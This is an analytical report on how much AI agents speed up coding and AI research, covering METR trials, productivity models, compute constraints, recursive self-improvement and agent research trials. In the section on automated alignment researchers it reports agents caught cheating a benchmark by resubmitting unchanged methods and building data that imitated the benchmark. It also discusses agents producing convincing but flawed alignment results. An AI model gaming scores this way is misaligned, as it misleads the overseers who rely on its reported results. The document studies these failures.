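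METR treats these figures as rough upper limits on the true gain. Transcripts leave out meetings and other work done without AI. In METR's example, someone who works four times as fast for four hours and at normal speed for another four works 2.5 times as fast overall. The model's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's in the 34 cases METR compared. In that comparison, nearly half of one person's estimated time came from work they would not have done without AI.

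Several staff members estimated their own gains at the end of the working day, and every estimate was below the model's figure. Users therefore don't always give the highest estimate, though these staff members didn't necessarily underestimate their gains, because the model's figure also relied on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI used similar model-based estimates for engineers working on OpenAI's Codex, and likewise treats the result as an upper limit on time saved.

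The staff member with the largest gain ran more than two main agents at once on average and often had at least ten sessions open. METR's trials randomised tasks one at a time, so they may understate the benefit to people who work like this. However, some of the extra work that parallel agents complete may be worth less.

The trials and the transcripts would produce different estimates even if both were accurate, because they cover different tasks. A METR note (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value from AI is at least the speed gain on the tasks people would have done before AI and at most the speed gain on the tasks they choose now that they have it.

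METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, and she still splits her day equally.

- Her old tasks were four documents and four pull requests. They took eight hours and would now take six, a speed gain of 1.33.
- She now completes four documents and eight pull requests in eight hours. Without AI this would have taken 12 hours, a speed gain of 1.5.
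- If the value of her day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a value gain of 1.41.

The gap between the two speed gains widens as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the lower limit is 1.67, the upper limit is 3, and the value gain is 2.24. METR's trials, which fix the tasks in advance, are closer to the lower limit, and its transcripts are closer to the upper one. But the calculation assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and plan their time accordingly. If they misjudge this, as they did in 2025, they may choose the wrong tasks, and the limits may no longer hold.

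### Whether the error grows as agents work longer alone

There are good reasons to expect larger errors. A programmer who has fixed hundreds of bugs can make a reasonable guess at how long another would take. But if an agent finishes a large project overnight, she may never have done anything like it by hand. Each month, it has also been longer since she last worked unaided. And if she runs several agents at once, she may not know how much of her own time a project took.

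More of the work may also fall on other people. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied work records from more than 700 firms, as described in Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). After firms adopted agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but their rate of completing features did not change significantly. The average time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back almost doubled. The study is observational, so other developments at these firms may have contributed. Still, it suggests how engineers could truthfully report writing code faster while their company finishes no more features.

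Users can also overlook work that an agent leaves unfinished. If they time a task only until the tests pass, they miss any repairs that come later. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a METR study in which four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed automated tests, some because the code didn't fix the problem. The study's newest models date from 2025, and the maintainers re-approved only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, so the standard was strict.

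Using AI may make people more confident that it saves time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people short tasks such as arithmetic and answering simple questions. People predicted that AI would save them 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved about 8 seconds, too little to distinguish from zero. They predicted their unaided times well, but they expected to need 43 seconds with AI and needed 86.

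In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to use AI for two tasks and others to work alone. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, against 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to believe that it was faster. This is direct evidence that experience can worsen the error, at least within one session. But every task took less than five minutes without AI, so much of the problem was the time spent writing a prompt, which hardly matters in a ten-hour project.

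Errors in reported speed may matter less as agents become more useful. Overestimating speed by a factor of 1.5 was enough to hide a slowdown in 2025, but if an agent makes someone ten times as fast, the same error leads them to report being 15 times as fast, and they are still right that it helps enormously. The error itself may also shrink, because more reliable agents should need fewer of the small corrections that are easy to forget. Someone who completes a long task with one request and one review has less to keep track of than someone who prompts an assistant 50 times in an afternoon.

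This depends on users continuing to review the work carefully. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed programmers at two points in time. Some said they had become less cautious, while others said they were spending more time checking whether code was correct and secure. The first group may feel faster partly because they check less for mistakes.

More users are probably wrong about how much time agents save than about whether they save any. A report of a 20% saving is weak evidence of a real one, because people have reported that much when AI was slowing them down. A report that a 20-hour job took two hours is much harder to explain without a real gain on that job.

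### What carries over to laboratories

None of the trials studied the staff of a frontier laboratory as a group. METR's participants mostly worked on mature open-source code. Laboratory researchers may write more new code, and Becker and colleagues thought AI could help substantially with that. Laboratory staff also have better models and more practice. Their true gain in speed may well be larger than any METR has measured, but they could misjudge it by more or less than METR's participants did.

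Suppose laboratory staff overestimate their speed gain by a factor of 1.5, an error like the one in 2025. If they report a gain of 4, their true gain is about 2.7, and correcting the error would delay the forecast date of an automated coder by about four months under Kokotajlo's method and his five-month doubling time. If they report a gain of 2, the delay would be about eight months, because the method subtracts one from the gain before extrapolating it. Both delays are small compared with the disagreement over when AI will automate research, so correcting users' estimates of their coding speed would not settle it.

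The trials also don't show whether misjudging one's speed leads to an earlier forecast, because none measured whether using AI changed participants' expectations about research automation. Fortune reported that the slowdown surprised both the programmers and the researchers. The clearest recorded change of forecast in response to the slowdown came from Lifland, who had read about the trial but hadn't taken part in it.

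## Models of research: how far faster coding speeds up the whole

Even a perfect measurement of how much agents speed up coding would not show how much they speed up research, because researchers also read, argue, wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. A few simple models relate the speed of one part of a job to the speed of the whole, and they help explain why honest users of the same agent can make different forecasts.

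### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer science, where engineers use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a fraction *p* of that time goes on work that an agent makes *s* times faster. That work now takes *p*/*s*, and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The project therefore becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

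times as fast. However large *s* gets, the rest of the work still takes 1 − *p*, so the project can never become more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast.

Consider an academic who spends 30% of a 40-hour week coding and a laboratory engineer who spends 60%. Both use an agent that makes coding four times as fast.

| | Academic (*p* = 0.3) | Laboratory engineer (*p* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding time before and after | 12 hours, then 3 | 24 hours, then 6 |
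| Time for the whole week's work | 31 hours | 22 hours |
| Overall speed gain | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Gain if the agent becomes twice as fast again | 1.36 | 2.1 |
| Ceiling, if coding took no time at all | 1.4 | 2.5 |

When a new model doubles the agent's speed, the engineer's whole week goes 16% faster and the academic's only 5% faster. Over several generations of models, the engineer keeps seeing substantial improvements. The academic is already close to the most that faster coding can speed up her work, and could reasonably report that new models no longer make much difference. Both would be describing the same agent accurately, but they would not have learned whether it can do the rest of their work.

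These shares are illustrative, because good figures on how each group spends its time are hard to find. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that little research or data exists on what AI research consists of. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 disagreed widely about how much of their time a capable agent would save. Job titles are also an unreliable guide, since the engineer in the earlier example who coded for 12 hours a week had the same share as the academic here.

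A laboratory also employs research scientists, whose work typically involves more research judgment and less code than the engineer's. If an engineer assumes the whole laboratory has sped up as much as her own work, she will probably overestimate its progress.

### When cheap labour changes the projects

Amdahl's law assumes that people carry on with the same projects. The usual reply is that faster coding changes which projects they attempt, so a calculation based on how they used to divide their time is misleading. Gustafson's law, a version of this reply from computer science, starts from the observation that people with faster computers tend to solve larger problems instead of finishing the old ones early.

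Suppose the engineer still spends 60% of her week coding, now at four times the speed. In one week she does work that would once have taken (1 − *p*) + *ps* = 0.4 + 2.4 = 2.8 weeks. This figure is an upper limit on her value gain, and Amdahl's law gives the lower limit, as in METR's earlier example of documents and pull requests.

If the value of someone's output is coding raised to the power *p*, times other work raised to the power 1 − *p*, her value gain is *s* to the power *p*. With *s* at 4, the three calculations give:

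| Share of time spent coding | Old projects only (Amdahl) | Value gain with a new mix of projects | All new work counted in full (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The values in the middle column also have no upper limit. Each additional piece of coding adds less than the one before, but it always adds something, so a fast enough agent could multiply someone's productivity by any amount without speeding up the rest of the job.

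Whether that is realistic depends on how well more engineering can make up for scarce research judgment. A team that can build experiments with very little work might test fifty ideas instead of picking five, and would then need much less skill at choosing. This works well if each test uses little compute, but the team still has to choose which ideas to test if each one occupies hundreds of chips for a week.

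### Computing power as a second input

Research on AI needs computing power, or compute, as well as labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A coding agent can prepare an experiment in an hour instead of a day, but researchers still need chips to run it.

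Faster coding may still help a laboratory get by with fewer chips. A team with more labour can catch bugs before an expensive run starts, write more efficient code, and learn more from small experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Substitution becomes easier as σ rises.

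A standard formula shows how much this matters. If labour *L* and compute *C* both start at 1 and have equal weight, the amount of research is

(½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays at 1. Its values for σ = 0 and σ = 1 are the limits that the formula approaches.

| σ | Research with four times the labour | Research with unlimited labour |
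|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | No ceiling |
| Infinite | 2.5 | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. At 0.25, quadrupling its labour gives a laboratory nearly all the benefit it could ever get from more labour, even from a million perfect agents.

Nobody knows the right value for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to estimate it from changes in the relative price of labour and compute. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion, an extreme acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself. It is unclear whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about how a method works in a very large model, but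 researchers already extrapolate usefully from small models and might get better at it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest, among other things, that laboratories ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. This would take little effort. In the equal-weight formula, answers of 1.2, 1.2 and 2 would correspond to a σ of about 0.25, and answers of 1.4, 1.4 and 2 to a σ of 1. The answers would still be opinions, but managers have some experience of getting more staff or more chips, which is more relevant to the question than watching an agent write code.

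Academics and laboratory engineers also have reason to disagree because their access to compute differs. An academic who shares a few chips with her department may find that an agent finishes her code on Monday but her experiment still starts on Friday, as it would have without the agent. An engineer with a generous allocation can start her run at once. Her employer's total supply of chips is still limited, but she may not notice as long as she gets her share.

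Some delays would remain even without a shortage of chips. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Laboratories can partly avoid this wait by improving a model after training instead of starting again, but it is unclear how far that can go.

### From engineering speed to AI progress

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much faster AI progress would become if agents sped up engineering at a laboratory. He was replying to an argument that large accelerations would follow soon after agents could complete eight-hour engineering tasks with a success rate of about 50%. He guessed that such agents would make engineering roughly twice as fast, then used three steps to convert this into a speedup of AI progress.

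- **Engineering to labour.** Engineering is most of the labour in AI research but not all of it. Making engineering *X* times faster is therefore worth making all research staff *X*^0.7 times faster.
- **Labour to research.** Research also needs compute, so making labour *Y* times faster makes research *Y*^0.6 times faster.
- **Research to AI progress.** Better algorithms and software account for 65% of AI progress. The rest comes mainly from using more compute for training, which continues at its old pace.

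Together, the steps make AI progress 0.35 + 0.65 × *X*^0.42 times as fast.

| Engineering speed | Labour | Research | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

All three numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt deliberately chose generous ones. His best guess for the share of progress that comes from research was 55%. With less generous values throughout, he expected doubling engineering speed to make AI progress only 1.15 times as fast.

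Greenblatt raises speeds to a power, which already allows for people changing their projects, so the objection to fixed shares is weaker here than against Amdahl's law. It also means he assumes a σ of 1 between labour and compute. If σ were 0.25 and labour kept its weight of 0.6, making engineering four times as fast would make AI progress 1.2 times as fast instead of 1.5. Greenblatt considered the model reasonable only for moderate accelerations, because he expected that speeding up engineering alone would eventually leave a laboratory short of research scientists.

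Later, in March 2026, Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold gain. If we treat that gain as engineering speed, the conversion implies that AI progress should have been about 1.5 times as fast. This agrees with Anthropic's view that such a gain would less than double progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

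METR's October assessment implies a somewhat larger effect, with AI making Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would require engineering to be almost six times as fast. Agents may have improved that much since March, or they may be helping with more than engineering. METR's estimate could also be too high.

Greenblatt also predicted how people would react once agents had transformed engineering but not yet automated it. He expected some people, particularly inside AI companies, to announce that full research automation was months away when a better-informed forecaster would think it fairly unlikely within a year. He expected sceptics to conclude that an explosion in progress was impossible because AI now wrote the code and no explosion had followed. Both groups would confuse the automation they could see with the much more complete automation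 being forecast. He still thought strong concern about the next two years would be justified at that point, because it might be very hard to rule out a dangerous jump from the next training run.

### How much more software gets finished

A research laboratory's output is hard to count, but other organisations' software shows whether faster coding has led to more finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI. They estimated how each generation of tools affected commits, the changes that developers save. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents to 180%.

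The effect shrank at each later stage of production. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps and no increase in total usage. They attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. That estimate doesn't cover substitution between labour and compute, so we can't use it to judge how far agents can make up for a shortage of chips.

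If 180% more commits meant that coding was 2.8 times as fast, then under Amdahl's law a 30% rise in releases would imply that coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. That is near the academic's share in the first table. But commits are only a rough measure of speed, because an agent may save its work more often than a person would. Developers may also not yet have released some of the projects they started with autonomous agents. The flat usage of apps matters less for laboratories, because a useful piece of research code may have only one user.

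*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a single company over 28 months. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged per month. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

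To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

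The gain also depended on the age of the repository. It averaged 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed experts on mature projects. A programmer at this company could have formed quite different opinions of the same agent depending on which repository she worked in.

He and colleagues looked for signs that developers were gaming the target and found few. Pull requests got larger, and a larger share of them added features or fixed bugs. But the company did not cap spending on AI tools, and average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. They therefore consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry, and they say that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

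The additional code also made more work for reviewers. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each had about twice as many to review. Amdahl's law assumes that the work an agent doesn't do takes as long as before. If the laboratory engineer spent four of her 16 non-coding hours on review and that time doubled, her week's work would take 26 hours instead of 22, and her speedup would fall from 1.8 times to 1.5 times.

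The company responded mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but the reversal rate would not reflect slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

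An organisation can therefore remove a bottleneck by no longer requiring people to do the work that causes it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between those who see human review as an obstacle to the gains expected from AI and those who want people to stay accountable for every change. One company, StrongDM, tells its agents that humans must not review code. A laboratory could similarly let agents interpret experimental results unchecked. Its staff would see research speed up immediately, but might not discover for months that some of the conclusions were wrong.

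### Whether faster research feeds on itself

In the models described so far, the agent is a tool with a fixed speed. In AI research, however, a better AI model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the laboratory hired nobody and bought no more chips. They find that this happens if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

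- **The return to research** is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, after allowing for improvements becoming harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The response of research effort to better models** is the unknown.
- **The response of models to better algorithms** is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Wiblin cited.

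The unknown must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code came out in February 2025. If AI gave engineers no benefit then and a fourfold gain now, the average gain per point is about 9%, since the 16th root of 4 is about 1.09. Meeting the 15% threshold over the same period would have required about a ninefold gain.

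They consider the reported fourfold gain very likely too high, and it covers only human work. They also cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. In their framework, an input's share of spending shows how much research depends on that input, provided the laboratory spends efficiently. With a share of one third, quadrupling labour would multiply research effort by only 1.6, or about 3% per point.

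Other reasonable assumptions could raise the estimated gain per point or lower the threshold. An average over 16 points would not show a recent change, and many programmers say that agents suddenly became useful in late 2025. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Chan and colleagues also cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, and a value of 1.9 would lower the threshold to about 8% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress probably isn't accelerating by itself yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues say that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not a separate finding.

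Programmers in METR's 2025 trial did not notice that AI had made their tasks take 19% longer. Even laboratory staff who move from one model to the next would have more trouble telling whether each model adds 9% or 15%, although that difference could determine whether progress accelerates by itself.

An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. Some of the easier targets have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Staff could see agents make impressive improvements in these areas and extrapolate from them just as the gains were running out.

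### How the same evidence fits opposite forecasts

The CSET workshop included researchers from frontier laboratories. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. They often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds.

| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the research |
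|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain helps to automate the remaining tasks, and human involvement falls towards zero |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but further improvements become too hard to find |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and limit the pace of the whole |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new work that only people can do |

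Suppose two colleagues both spend 60% of their time coding, and both correctly observe that an agent has made their coding four times as fast and their projects 1.8 times as fast. One expects an intelligence explosion in which agents speed up the other 40% just as much within a year, making their projects four times as fast. The other expects that work to stay as slow as it is now, which by Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 2.5 times, however fast coding becomes. What they have seen so far is about equally likely under either forecast (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so both can reasonably go on disagreeing.

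More evidence of the same kind may not settle the disagreement. When agents take over a larger share of tasks, someone who expects fast progress can say this will speed up the automation of the rest. Someone who expects slow progress can say agents are taking the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, and will soon run out of them. Failures are also ambiguous. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which could mean that they lacked general intelligence or that they needed better software around them.

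Toner and colleagues suggest several observations that would better distinguish the pictures. If people keep having to take on new kinds of work that agents can't do, that would be evidence for the expanding pie. Laboratories could also track how often people intervene in each type of task, or the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship. Researchers could measure how quickly agents progress from engineering to conducting experiments, then to proposing ideas, then to setting a research strategy. But evidence about the last two may not appear until shortly before full automation, and Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for either when the report came out in January 2026.

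## Trials of agents on research tasks beyond coding

A researcher who sees an agent take over her coding and concludes that agents will take over the rest of her research assumes that they will learn the other work much as they learned to program. In 2026, several groups tested this assumption by giving agents research tasks that involved more than writing code.

### Why skill at coding might carry over, and why it might not

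Much AI research consists of code, and many experiments end in a number, such as a test score, that shows whether an idea worked. Developers can train a model on work like this by letting it attempt a task thousands of times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Dwarkesh Patel, whom noahpinion quotes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, says that wherever people can check answers and give models enough practice, models have gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. He expects the same in AI research because, like mathematics, it is easy to check.

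Anthropic adds that most progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, come years apart. The company also suggests that models may lack research taste only for a time, as they once lacked the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

The argument against transfer is that models would get far less practice at choosing research questions, because feedback on each choice is slow and often unclear. A project might take three months, and if it fails, the idea may have been bad, the code may have had a bug, or the model may have been too small. A laboratory could get feedback faster by running many projects at once, but each would use chips, and somebody would still have to interpret the results.

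*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies a similar argument to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Important parts of this research are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents spot. Training agents on ratings from people who missed those errors would reward the errors too.

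Both sides can accept that agents do well on tasks whose results a machine can score. They disagree about how much of research consists of such tasks, and automatically scored benchmarks can't resolve that disagreement.

### Research with a fixed target

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that real training runs could speed up by that much.

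In April 2026, Anthropic also published a trial in which agents designed their own experiments to find out how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many working hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

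*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five "automated alignment researchers", agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read a shared survey of the literature, propose a training method, write it up, train a small model for about 30 minutes, and share the score with the other agents. The rules disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

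On each benchmark, a method's score was the fraction of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

where 1 is a perfect score. A method that raised a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore achieved 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, which penalises neglecting any one of them. For example, fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

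The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures, and the top method for each also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

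Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people could not. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If all 150 were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

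They also tested whether the agents needed people to set their direction, by starting 30 runs from a human idea and letting agents choose their own direction in another 30. The ideas came from experienced researchers, but they did not improve performance on a problem that people had already defined. How people defined the problem did matter, because agents that optimised a single benchmark instead of several produced methods that did not generalise. Whoever chose the benchmarks had therefore already supplied some of the research judgment.

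Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs in which monitoring caught cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others had built training data to imitate the benchmark.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested one small part of research judgment, deciding what to do next in an investigation. It collected Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, gave various Claude models only the work up to each moment, and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, given the rest of the session as well, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

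The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, the company's best in April 2026, the figure was 64%. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so a score above 50% does not mean that the model has better judgment than the researcher. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% both applied to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions on most decisions only if more than two thirds of the user's moves had room for improvement. If a fifth of them did,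 the judge would prefer its suggestions about 29% of the time.

The 20% figure is some evidence that the Claude judge did not simply prefer Claude's answers. Hindsight bias is harder to rule out, because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. The judge could therefore have rated the model too high when the researcher had taken a detour and too low when the researcher had chosen well.

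### Open-ended questions

Independent researchers ran the trial that left the most work to the agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate in use. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

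Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional chips for experiments, and full web access. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and typeset their papers. People intervened to fix a fault in the surrounding software, extend the original deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personality traits paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6.

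The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the reviewers thought they resembled their own early approaches. When those ideas ran into difficulties, the agents abandoned them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data and settled for less ambitious claims. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The other dismissed six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

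The agents also had AI reviewers for their drafts. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance and identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think that a reliable AI reviewer could allow rapid progress, because developers could train on its verdicts. That would weaken the main argument against transfer. But both papers were bad, so the trial can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

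Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the software built for it. The earlier agent had relied mostly on synthetic changes to its data. The new one found a real-world dataset but still made no novel contribution. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving little for larger experiments or writing. The similar outcome makes it less likely that the first result was due to one model or to unsuitable software.

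The trial has serious limits. It covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. No people attempted the questions under the same six-day limit, and the original authors had taken months. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have led them to claim a negative result when they had found nothing. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias.

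Their collaborators' predictions are a partial check on this. Before seeing any results, twelve of them gave a median probability of 30% that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve. That was too pessimistic, and someone who used coding agents every day might have predicted better.

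Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these. If laboratories mainly need to improve well-defined scores, agents could greatly speed up their work while failing this kind of trial.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI claimed to have achieved an automated research intern, but the claim covers only well-defined tasks under human direction, which are easier. OpenAI set no minimum success rate, so an agent could qualify even if it couldn't recover from a bad research plan by itself. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

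OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, left out those with uncertain outcomes, and reports that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, drew a less encouraging conclusion from the company's charts. He found that without human help, the success rate was only 86% even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's research at roughly 15 minutes, and saw little difference between July and the average for all seven months. The scenario *AI 2027* had forecast a horizon of about 11 hours for July on coding tasks, 44 times as long.

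Both readings can be right, because OpenAI's rising success rates may include tasks that people helped with. Researchers were also delegating more complex work over the period, so the agents could have improved even if their success rate stayed flat. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since one three-hour task can be much more clearly specified than another.

Naam argues that full automation would require agents to reliably complete long sequences of research tasks. An agent with an 86% chance of success on each task would complete ten in a row only about 22% of the time if nobody repaired its failures. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested could repair crashing machines but were much worse at recovering from a bad research plan.

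### METR's findings in November

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is more recent, but METR did not set agents any research tasks for it. METR estimated a doubling in how fast the models improve at "well specified tasks", Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In a summary reprinted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

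If METR is right, a laboratory can become much faster while people still direct the research. Anthropic had argued in June that this would happen even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because each person could steer far more work. But a speedup does not show that the laboratory's agents are acquiring taste.

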